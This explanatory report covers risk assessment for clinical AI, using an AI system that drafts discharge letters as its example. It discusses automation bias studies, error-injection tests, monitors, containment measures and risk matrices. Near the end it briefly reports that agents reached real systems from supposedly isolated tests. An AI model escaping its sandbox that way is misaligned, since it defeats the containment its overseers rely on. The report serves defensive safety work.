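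The detection score in an FMEA combines all three into one guess, which is partly why teams disagree about it. *AI Mismatches* (2025) suggests asking the question before building the product, by plotting how easily users can detect its errors against how much effort they need to fix them. Some ideas that looked valuable lost their appeal because they needed so much checking.

### Why AI drafts are hard to check

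Many organisations rely on people to catch AI errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depend mainly on human evaluation. Human review can work well. In clinical notes made with speech recognition, it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts such notes. But a language model's mistakes are probably harder to notice than misheard words, which often look odd on the page, because they tend to read as smoothly as the rest of its writing.

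Deloitte Australia's 2025 report to a government department cited nonexistent references. Neither the firm nor the department caught them before the department published the report. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed them after publication. He told reporters that one reference credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to refund part of its fee.

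An invented reference has an author, a year and a sensible title, just like a real one, so a reader sees almost no sign on the page that it is fake. Looking it up makes the problem very clear. Rudge did not need to look it up because he knew the supposed author's work. Fluent writing probably also makes reviewers less suspicious, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

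There is better evidence that people miss errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more targets when fewer images contained one. In one of the studies, they missed over half when 10% of images contained a target. In the fault tree, copying mistakes are much rarer, at 0.6% of drafts. Pooling several people's answers didn't remove the effect, and a majority vote can make it worse. If three people each miss 55% of errors independently, the majority misses 57%. A hospital could avoid this by letting any one person stop a letter, though it would get more false alarms.

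As a model becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer and so harder to notice. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), people looked for a T among similar L-shapes. Simulated AI output marked the supposed T with a box and was right 50% to 95% of the time. People were less likely to notice its errors when its accuracy was very high, even though the instructions warned them that it could be wrong. They also found it much harder to spot a T that had no box than to reject a box around an L.

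A better model can still be worth having even if people catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose the discharge assistant made 20 copying mistakes per 10,000 letters instead of 60, and the doctor's catch rate fell from 70% to 40%. Then 12 mistakes would get past the doctor instead of 18. If the hospital assumed that the catch rate would stay at 70%, it would wrongly expect only 6. People don't always trust reliable systems too much. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement justified.

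To check the draft properly, the doctor also has to open the record and find the current prescription, which uses up some of the time the draft saved. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to AI more often when its output is harder to verify.

### Experiments on automation bias

The largest recent experiment is also one of the closest to checking a letter against a record. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure, supposedly from an AI system, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had planted errors of several kinds:

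| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A spelling mistake, such as confused digits | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

Anyone can find the first two by comparing two numbers, as with a miscopied dose. The third is more like a dose that matches the record but doesn't suit the patient. Participants had the rules on the screen and still missed most of these errors. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so people may well do worse at work, where errors are rarer.

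Participants who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A hospital could therefore compare how many clicks its software requires to correct a suggested dose and to accept one.

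Doctors with AI training can also be misled. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

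The trial had no group without AI, so the gap could partly reflect help from good recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below it.

Experience helps people notice failures to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

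Other results are milder. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification before seeing an AI system's advice. Members of the public then switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, but the experiment didn't test that. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check carefully.

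These differences make it risky to rely on a catch rate from a published experiment. The doctors on a ward know their patients and are responsible for them, which should help them notice mistakes, but they also see far fewer errors than the participants did.

### Editing an AI outline

Reviewers often edit a draft instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) studied two oncologists, each with over ten years of experience, who outlined the prostate and nearby organs on CT scans. They first drew the outlines by hand. Two months later, they edited outlines from a commercial AI tool for the same patients. Three experts agreed on a reference outline for comparison.

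The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (first volume + second volume)

For the prostate, the average overlap with the reference in 25 patients was:

| Outline | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AI, then edited | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

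Editing closed about two-thirds of the gap between the AI's outlines and the hand-drawn ones. Yet the two oncologists agreed more when they started from the AI's version. In 15 of the patients, their outlines overlapped by 0.89, compared with 0.78 when they drew by hand. A clinic that judged quality by how well its doctors agree would have seen an improvement even though the outlines were further from the reference. For the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, the edited outlines generally overlapped with the reference about as well as the hand-drawn ones.

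Automation bias is one explanation. Arjmandi and colleagues also suggest that the oncologists may have deliberately accepted outlines they considered good enough. In support of this, the team made new treatment plans for nine patients per oncologist from each set of outlines, and all the plans met the clinic's criteria. This offers limited reassurance, because the comparison appears to score each plan on the outline it was built around, so a plan could score well even if its outline was slightly wrong.

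### Planting errors to test a check

A hospital can measure its own catch rate with an error-injection test, in which it plants known errors in the workflow and counts how many of them people catch.

1. Choose realistic errors, preferably from the FMEA or the hospital's own incident reports. Keep the types separate, since Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of one type and 31% of another.
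2. Plant them blind. Staff can know that tests take place, but not when or what to look for. The errors should be scattered among ordinary letters during ordinary shifts.
3. Make sure that no planted error can reach a patient. The hospital could use fictitious patients, or have someone outside the test hold back every affected letter after the doctor signs it.
4. Count the catches, and also count the correct drafts that reviewers wrongly reject.
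5. Report an interval as well as a percentage.

Suppose doctors catch 14 of 20 planted copying mistakes. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 88%. If their true rate were 46%, they would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 14 or more, and if it were 88%, they would have a 2.5% chance of catching 14 or fewer. Even if they caught all 20, their true miss rate could still be about one in six. With 140 catches out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

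A wide interval can still be enough to make a decision. If doctors miss between 12% and 54% of copying mistakes, and the pharmacist misses 20% of those that remain, copying mistakes cause between 1.4 and 6.5 wrong doses per 10,000 letters. In the fault tree, outdated records cause 8, so the hospital should fix the record-keeping first even if the doctors' true miss rate is at the top of the interval.

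The test measures only how often doctors catch the errors that the hospital plants. To test the check against failure B, someone has to create fictitious patients whose records omit a dose change that their consultant made. The doctors would probably catch none of these errors, and a result of 0 out of 20 might persuade a manager who regards the doctor's signature as a general safeguard that it doesn't protect against this failure.

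### Five physicists and twenty treatment plans

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant. The user enters the dose and the margin (the extra strip around the target that allows for movement), and a medical physicist later reviews the finished plan.

The researchers prepared plans for 20 prostate patients and entered wrong values for five of them. Four plans had a 3 mm margin on all sides instead of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere. Two had a dose of 66 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) instead of 60, and one of these also had the wrong margin. Five physicists reviewed every plan in their usual way. They had the clinic's standard instructions, but not the form with the entered values, and nobody told them to look for margin errors.

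A wrong margin leaves part of the proper target with too little radiation. The dose that reached at least 98% of the prostate target fell from a median of 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the required 57. But the plan still met its dose objectives on screen, because the software measured the dose within the target created with the wrong margin.

The physicists were fairly good at spotting wrong doses. Four of the five caught the one in the first ten plans and three caught the one in the second ten, with no false alarms. That makes 7 out of 10 on the study's list of cases, although the abstract gives 80%. For margins, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

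| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, out of 4 | Correct margins wrongly flagged, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 6 |
| Fourth | 4 | 11 |
| Fifth | 4 | 14 |

Together the five physicists caught 12 of 20 errors, or 60%, but three caught all of theirs and two never commented on margins. Treating these as 20 independent attempts would give an interval of 36% to 81%. The effective sample is five physicists, three of whom check margins, and the interval for that is about 15% to 95%. A hospital that plants 20 errors should therefore spread them over as many doctors as it can.

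The false alarms are just as serious. If 1 plan in 100 had a wrong margin, the three physicists who checked margins would raise about 64 false alarms for every real error, and the clinic would soon start ignoring them. Two of the physicists had measured the margins with an on-screen ruler, which is difficult on a three-dimensional shape. The third had recreated the margins in different software, which draws slightly different shapes from the same numbers.

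Court and colleagues tried two ways of helping the reviewers. In the second ten plans, each target's name included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". This made no difference, apparently because reviewers paid little attention to the names. The physicists then reviewed the first ten plans again with an extra outline for comparison, which didn't help either. One physicist who had ignored margins started flagging them in this last round after learning that they were an issue, which is a good reason to keep such tests blind.

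The study was small, included physicists from only one institution, and left out the checks by oncologists and radiation therapists. Withholding the form also made the task harder than in a clinic where reviewers read it. Even so, "a physicist reviews the plan" would clearly be too optimistic an FMEA entry for margin errors. Court and colleagues now want to make the errors less likely by setting default margins for each hospital and adding an alert when a user changes them. They have not yet tested how well this works.

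### Automatic monitors

Software can check every letter without getting tired, but the rarity of errors is a problem here too. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of copying mistakes and wrongly flags 2% of correct drafts. In 10,000 letters it would catch 54 of the 60 mistakes and raise about 199 false alarms, so only about one alert in five would be real. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes the same problem with software that looks for mislabelled blood samples. It recommends reporting the number of alerts and the work they cause, because overall accuracy can look excellent even when most alerts are false.

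A monitor may also produce plenty of findings and still miss all the errors. In an audit experiment by Boston and colleagues, runs with planted errors looked just like clean ones. The 220 runs covered 120 bundles of synthetic financial documents from fictional companies. The researchers ran 100 of the bundles twice, once without an error and once with a planted one, such as a wrong total or dates in an impossible order. They ran the other 20 only without an error.

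The AI system under test had two known integration defects. One part treated every document as an invoice. Another was supposed to compare documents with each other, but it received nothing to compare and passed everything. Of the 10,453 findings the monitors recorded, 10,057 came from the invoice problem, which occurred with or without a planted error.

The severity rules sent only about 2% of the findings to people, which saves a lot of reading but is poor evidence that people would read the right ones. Of those 243 findings, 220 arose because the simulator counted hidden computer files as missing documents, and nothing links the other 23 to the planted errors. Boston and colleagues, most of whom work at the firm Reins AI, argue that monitoring is useful at this stage because it reveals the integration defects. That seems right for this system, though the data are synthetic and cover one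 audit procedure. A hospital should still plant errors again after repairing such defects, since a monitor that has found one kind of problem may miss others.

### What improves detection

The most obvious improvement is to show the source of each dose so that the doctor can check it against the record in a few seconds. The evidence for this is indirect. People defer to AI more when checking is difficult, so easier checking should help, but the extra labels in the physics study had no effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of AI decisions don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, though a link to the source differs from an explanation. To reveal an omitted drug, the software would have to show the record's whole drug list beside the draft's.

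Some direct evidence supports warning people about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three different models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which cue helped, and the traffic light could stay green if all three models miss the same error.

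The AI system could also withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this increased false negatives despite the overall benefit. If the system left a dose blank, the doctor would at least have to open the record.

Independent recalculation gives people a signal they wouldn't otherwise have. *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* describes software that checks patients and materials before eye surgery. It identified 30 near misses (0.16% of cases), mostly mistakes in preparing artificial lenses. Before its introduction, staff had reported nine (0.048%). Staff don't report every near miss, which probably explains some of the difference, so the software may not have caught three times as many as staff did.

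For the discharge letter, ordinary code could compare every dose in the draft with the record and catch most copying mistakes. It would need to allow for harmless differences in format, such as "2.5 mg" and "2.50 mg". It couldn't catch errors caused by an outdated record, because it would be checking the draft against that same record.

Sampling can find failures that all the routine checks miss. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-benefit payments, with assumed error and detection rates. When people reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target error rate, even if the AI found every error it could detect. When people also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 27 reached it. With this combined approach, however, flagged cases got no second review, so a reviewer's failure to correct a real error did more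 damage than a missed flag.

Even a modest random sample of discharge letters could reveal outdated doses. If 40 letters in 10,000 contain an outdated dose, a senior pharmacist who compares 500 letters a year with what the consultants intended has an 87% chance of finding at least one. The pharmacist may not find it until weeks after the patient went home.

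## Can the failure be contained?

A pharmacist who discovers a wrong dose weeks late may have found the only wrong letter or one of fifty. Suppose two failures each happen about once a year. In one, a doctor mistypes the dose while editing a letter. In the other, someone changes the assistant's prompt, which corrupts some of the doses on every ward until somebody finds out. Each affected patient suffers the same harm, and each wrong letter is equally hard to spot. An FMEA team could reasonably give both failures the same severity, occurrence and detection scores, although the first affects one patient and the second may affect dozens.

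The classic ratings have no separate score for this difference. The team could raise the severity score for the prompt change, which would improve the ranking, but the score wouldn't show whether to make wrong doses less harmful or to stop them spreading. Boston and colleagues rated the breadth and duration of a failure's effects, but they dropped the detection score to do so.

### The parts of containment

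Containment is easier to assess in parts:

| Part | Question | Possible answer for the discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | What can the AI step read, change or send? | It drafts letters for every ward but can't change the record |
| Speed | How much can it do before anyone could step in? | 200 letters a day |
| Reversibility | Which effects can people undo? | A wrong draft, but not tablets the patient has taken |
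| Time to detect | How long until someone notices? | Days or weeks |
| Time to stop | How long from noticing until the failure ends? | An hour, or days if only the vendor can change the prompt |
| Recovery | How much of the damage can people find and repair? | Most of it, if the hospital logs which prompt produced each letter |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sorts the effects of actions into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible. A doctor can reverse a wrong draft. A hospital can't unsend a letter, but it can compensate by sending a correction. A pharmacy order that waits an hour before anyone fills it is pausable, and a swallowed tablet is irreversible. The paper also recommends describing "undo" by its consequences. For example, deleting a letter from the hospital's own system doesn't remove the pharmacy's copy.

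Recovering from an error therefore has to include correcting its copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that people who roll back an error in an AI agent should also repair whatever the agent derived from it, such as summaries, cached plans and external outputs. A wrong dose could similarly spread to the pharmacy's computer, the family doctor's records and a list on the patient's fridge, and staff can correct only the copies they know about.

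### Estimating the number of affected cases

A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

cases affected = error rate × volume per day × days until stopped

Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt change corrupts the dose in 2% of letters and the hospital sends 200 letters a day. If someone finds the fault and withdraws the prompt after 14 days, the fault has affected:

0.02 × 200 × 14 = 56 letters

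Now suppose a pharmacist compares 10 random letters a day with what the consultants intended, and recognises every error. The chance of seeing at least one wrong dose on a given day is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183

On average, the pharmacist finds the fault after about 5.5 days (1 / 0.183), when it has affected about 22 letters. There is a 6% chance that the fault is still undiscovered after 14 days.

A rarer fault takes longer to find but does not affect more letters. At an error rate of 0.2%, the pharmacist takes about 50 days on average to find an error, by which time about 20 letters have gone out with a wrong dose. The pharmacist checks one letter in 20, so roughly 20 bad letters go out for each one the pharmacist finds. The hospital can therefore choose the size of its daily sample without knowing the error rate, but it does need to know the pharmacist's miss rate, for example from an error-injection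 test. If the pharmacist misses 30% of the errors, the fault affects about 30 letters instead of 22.

The estimate assumes that someone who sees one bad letter recognises a wider fault and stops it at once. A pharmacist could easily take the error for an ordinary copying mistake. If the hospital then needs two more days to withdraw the prompt, another 8 letters will be wrong.

### Faults that spread at Anthropic and Microsoft

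The error rate can also change during a fault. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. An estimate based on the initial 0.8% and the length of the fault would have been far too low.

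A fault that affects a small share of requests can still reach a large share of users, so the choice of unit also matters. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Similarly, a fault in 2% of letters could reach every ward.

Anthropic's engineers already used spot checks and released changes to small groups first. Their evaluations still missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints were also hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

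Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case closer to the hospital's. On 16 April 2026, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's standing prompt to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but broader testing then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. A software bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning lasted longer, from 26 March to 10 April, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

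*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services, using records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Engineers also took about 70% longer on average to bring the generative AI incidents under control. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so mature services may do better. Still, a hospital could be too optimistic if it uses ordinary software to estimate how long an AI failure would take to stop.

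### How laboratories limit the damage in advance

Clinical laboratories decide in advance how many bad results they can tolerate. Their staff regularly test control samples with known values to check that an analyser still measures correctly. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* (Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna et al., 2025) describes how a Spanish hospital planned these checks for 35 tests. The hospital aimed to ensure that, even in the worst case, fewer than one unreliable result would be expected to reach patients between two checks.

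The interval between checks depends on the quality of the method and the number of samples. *Risk-based redesign of internal quality control procedures for emergency immunoassays* sets limits ranging from 45 patient samples per check for the least reliable methods to 1,000 for the most reliable. Dividing the limit by the daily volume gives the number of days between checks. For example, a test with a limit of 200 samples and a volume of 50 a day needs a check every four days.

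The Spanish laboratory also applies stricter checks when an analyser starts up, because errors are more likely then, and it holds back patients' results until the next check succeeds. A hospital could do the same when it introduces a new prompt. If the pharmacist checked 100 of the first day's 200 letters, the chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of letters would be 87%. Holding the letters until the pharmacist had finished would usually prevent all the harm. Holding them for the ordinary check of 10 letters would achieve little, because that check finds the fault on the first day only 18% of the time.

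The comparison has limits. The laboratory's calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and that the analyser performs consistently, which is doubtful for a language model. Also, patients who are ready to go home can't wait long for a letter.

### Which agents need real-time detection

Checking daily samples is too slow for an agent that could message every patient on a ward within a minute. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, released in September 2025 by the non-profit Partnership on AI, offers a way to decide where faster checks are necessary. Its authors come from companies, universities and civil society. Real-time failure detection means software that follows an agent's actions as they happen, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person.

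The need for it depends on three factors:

- Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Access to sensitive data and effects on someone's health count as high stakes. Scheduling and summarising count as low.
- Reversibility is how easily people can correct or undo a failure. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible. Actions in a test environment count as reversible.
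- Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions is "unconstrained". An agent with fixed tools and no lasting memory is "constrained".

Here are the three factors for the discharge assistant and for a hypothetical agent that books follow-up appointments:

| Factor | Drafting discharge letters | Booking appointments and texting patients |
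|---|---|---|
| Stakes | High, because it uses sensitive data and affects health | Low, because it does scheduling |
| Reversibility | Closer to reversible, because a doctor can correct the draft | Irreversible, because it sends messages |
| Affordances | Constrained, if it has fixed tools and no lasting memory | Unconstrained, if it chooses its tools and remembers earlier sessions |

The factors conflict for both tasks, and the tables include no rule for combining them. The booking agent arguably needs real-time detection more, despite its lower stakes, because nobody reviews its work before it affects patients. Its "low" rating is also questionable, since a patient on apixaban who misses a kidney test because of a wrong text message could stay on the wrong dose. For the drafting assistant, a check before the doctor sees the draft would probably be enough, though neither this check nor real-time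 detection would reveal an outdated record.

Partnership on AI recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across several steps, but warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns reach and reversibility into a score for software that repairs online services:

rollback confidence = 1 − (reach / widest reach) × (1 − reversibility)

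The software carries out an action by itself if the action scores at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person to approve it. Restoring an old configuration has a reversibility of 0.90, so it goes ahead even at the widest reach, where it scores 0.90. A restart has a reversibility of only 0.10, so at the widest reach it scores 0.10 and needs approval. At a quarter of that reach, it scores 0.775 and goes ahead.

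This score would be a poor guide for the hospital. "Widest" means the widest reach among the actions being considered in that incident, so adding a drastic option makes the others look safer. The formula also leaves out severity. An irreversible action still goes ahead if its reach is at most 40% of the widest, and a dangerous message to a single patient could easily meet that condition. The reversibility values come from only 30 labelled cases.

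### Measures that limit the damage

Designers can improve containment without knowing exactly how a failure will begin:

| Measure | Example for the discharge letter | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, meaning only the access a task needs | The assistant can't send letters or change prescriptions | Less reach |
| Staged release | One ward in ten tries a new prompt first | Less reach |
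| Drafts before sending | Each letter waits for a doctor's signature | Time to detect the failure before it does harm |
| Reversible actions | The pharmacy can cancel an order for an hour | Easier recovery |
| Circuit breaker, an automatic cut-out | Drafting stops if pharmacists query more than ten doses in a day | Less time to stop |
| Compartments | Each ward has its own copy of the prompt, so an edit on one ward can't affect the others | Less reach |
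| Safe failure | If the record system is down, the draft has a marked gap instead of yesterday's drug list | Easier detection |

Staged release is especially effective when the hospital concentrates its checks on the trial. If one ward in ten uses the new prompt, the assistant writes 20 letters a day with it. If the pharmacist checks 10 of those, finding a 2% fault still takes about 5.5 days on average, but the fault affects about 2 letters instead of 22. A 14-day trial has a 94% chance of revealing it. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised that changes that could make the model less capable would have gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release.

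The trial ward has to resemble the others, though. A prompt that mishandles doses based on body weight might work on an adult ward but fail with children. Staged release also covers only the changes that someone thinks to stage, and the traffic change that worsened Anthropic's 2025 fault had looked routine.

For agents with more freedom, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested limits on the agent's process, files, network access, number of requests and budget. These limits have to be outside the agent's control. Pan and colleagues suggest routing every tool call, request for credentials and external message through an independent checkpoint that the agent can't disable. The response can then match the risk: extra logging, a pause, a request for human approval, a block or complete isolation.

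When recovery is impossible, precautions have to come before the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it justifies beforehand. On this view, the hospital should put its strictest check just before the pharmacy dispenses the tablets.

### Failures that nobody listed

The best argument for containment is that it can work even when the list of failures is incomplete. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, start from the usual formula for total risk:

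R = Σ fᵢ × cᵢ

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of event i and cᵢ is its consequence. The analyst adds up the products for all listed events, so an unlisted event adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. Gutfraind and Bier argue that nobody can list all the events for a system built on a language model, especially when attackers adapt to its defences.

They therefore propose more than 100 strategies that don't depend on probabilities, drawn from fields such as nuclear engineering, aviation and medicine. Some, including FMEA and HAZOP, help find failures. Others, such as compartments, fail-safe designs, automatic containment and rapid-shutdown devices, limit damage. These limits reduce the consequences of many events at once. For example, if only one ward uses a new prompt, it can spoil at most 20 letters a day, whether it changes doses, leaves out drugs or mixes up patients.

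The evidence that this catalogue helps with AI is thin. In an earlier project to reduce hallucinations, which Gutfraind co-authored, the researchers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. Another 31% were already in use or under consideration. These figures don't measure whether the strategies prevented any failures.

Srikumar takes nearly the opposite view in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*. She led the AI safety work behind the Partnership on AI scheme, and she argues that constraints alone work only if people can predict failures, while monitoring exists for the failures they can't predict. She is right that a limit blocks only the routes to harm that someone thought of. A cap on letters won't contain a failure if the assistant can also change the record. But monitoring also depends on assumptions, because someone has to decide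 what counts as abnormal. For the discharge assistant, the routes to harm are few and easy to list, so limits seem the safer foundation, but an agent with dozens of tools needs both limits and monitoring.

### When limits get in the way

Limits slow people down. Holding letters to check them delays discharges, and an agent without access to the record can't correct errors in it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes the task as finding the tightest limits that still let the agent do its job. Staff may work around limits that are too tight, for instance by sharing a password that gives wider access.

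Safeguards can also cause failures. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can introduce new ways to fail, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A circuit breaker could stop the discharge assistant on a Friday afternoon, leaving tired junior doctors to write 40 letters by hand. If the circuit breaker depends on pharmacists' queries, it won't work when they are too busy to raise them, which is also when the other checks are weakest.

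A few simple rules may therefore work better than a separate rule for every danger. Costa-Pallaruelo and colleagues first drew up seven plans for their laboratory's checks. To make the work manageable without automated tools, they adopted two general plans and kept stricter individual plans for only ten tests.

### Testing containment before it matters

Many teams count on rollback, a return to an earlier version that can stop a fault before anyone understands the cause. In the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, code bugs caused 21.5% of the failures, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes, because engineers under time pressure preferred quicker measures such as rollback. Yet researchers have paid little attention to rollback for AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and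 other records between tasks, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure instead of an informal instruction to restore the old prompt. The old prompt may no longer work if the vendor has since changed the model or its connection to the record system. The recovery package should therefore also include details such as tool versions, settings and the steps for restoring the agent's memory. A rehearsal can reveal unwanted side effects. For example, if staff restore yesterday's queue of letters, the software might send them all again.

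Another test is fault injection, in which the team deliberately breaks something and watches what happens. Whereas planted errors in letters measure how well a reviewer checks, these faults test the whole response. Pan and colleagues list crashes, omissions and wrong values as suitable faults for agents. The hospital could try three:

| Injected fault | Desired response | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
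| The record system stops responding | The draft has a marked gap where the drug list should be | Minutes until the ward knows |
| A test prompt alters some doses for fictitious patients | The daily check reveals the pattern | Days until someone notices |
| The vendor is unavailable on a Sunday | The manager on duty switches the assistant off | Minutes until drafting stops |

The test itself needs to be contained. In 2026, several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reported the cases Pan and colleagues mention, in which agents reached real systems from supposedly isolated tests.

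The hospital should time detection, stopping and recovery separately. Suppose the drills suggest that staff would take five days to notice the faulty prompt, one day to withdraw it and three more to reach the patients. At four letters a day for six days, the prompt would affect 24 letters. No more letters would go wrong after that, but the 24 patients could still be taking the wrong dose during the last three days, adding 72 patient-days of exposure. A log of which prompt produced each letter might shorten those three days, but a better detector wouldn't. The hospital should record the slowest drill as well as the average, since real faults also happen at night and on holidays.

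A drill also lets the hospital measure what share of bad letters its staff miss. After a real fault, staff know how many bad letters they have found but not how many remain. If the hospital plants 24 wrong letters among fictitious patients and staff trace 21, they have missed one in eight.

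## Do scores and probabilities rank risks better than labels?

A hospital that can afford only one repair this year has to choose between copying mistakes (failure A) and outdated records (failure B). With the illustrative figures for the discharge letter, it could rank them in three ways:

| Method | Failure A | Failure B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-likelihood matrix | Catastrophic and remote: "serious" | Catastrophic and remote: "serious" | A tie |
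| Risk priority number (RPN) | 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 | 8 × 4 × 9 = 288 | B first |
| Fault tree | 3.6 wrong doses per 10,000 letters | 8 wrong doses per 10,000 letters | B causes 2.2 times as many |

The failures tie in the matrix because they have the same severity and both are "remote". Rating the drafts instead of the dispensed doses wouldn't break the tie. The errors occur in 60 and 40 of every 10,000 drafts, so both would be "occasional" and "high".

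B has the higher RPN only because of its detection score. Severity times occurrence is 40 for A and 32 for B, so a team that left out detection would fix the copying mistakes first. B also ranks first in the fault tree, although it is rarer, because the doctor's check works only against A.

Labels can produce the right order too if they take detection into account, as they do in the influence-and-consequence grid.

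Even then, the hospital can't tell from two labels, or from two RPNs, which have no unit, how much more it should be willing to pay to repair the record-keeping. It can work this out from the number of wrong doses each fix would prevent. Having the consultant confirm the drug list would prevent 6 per 10,000 letters, while a model that makes half as many copying mistakes would prevent 1.8, so the confirmation is better value unless it costs more than 3.3 times as much as the model.

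### Cox's argument against risk matrices

Ties are a fairly mild problem. The risk analyst Tony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his reasoning.

Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and risk is one multiplied by the other. A two-by-two matrix splits each scale at 0.5. A risk is "high" if both values are above 0.5, "low" if both are below, and "medium" otherwise. Now compare two risks:

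- 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24, which is "low"
- 0.51 × 0.10 = 0.05, which is "medium"

A team that started with the "medium" risk would be working on the smaller one, although the other is nearly five times as large.

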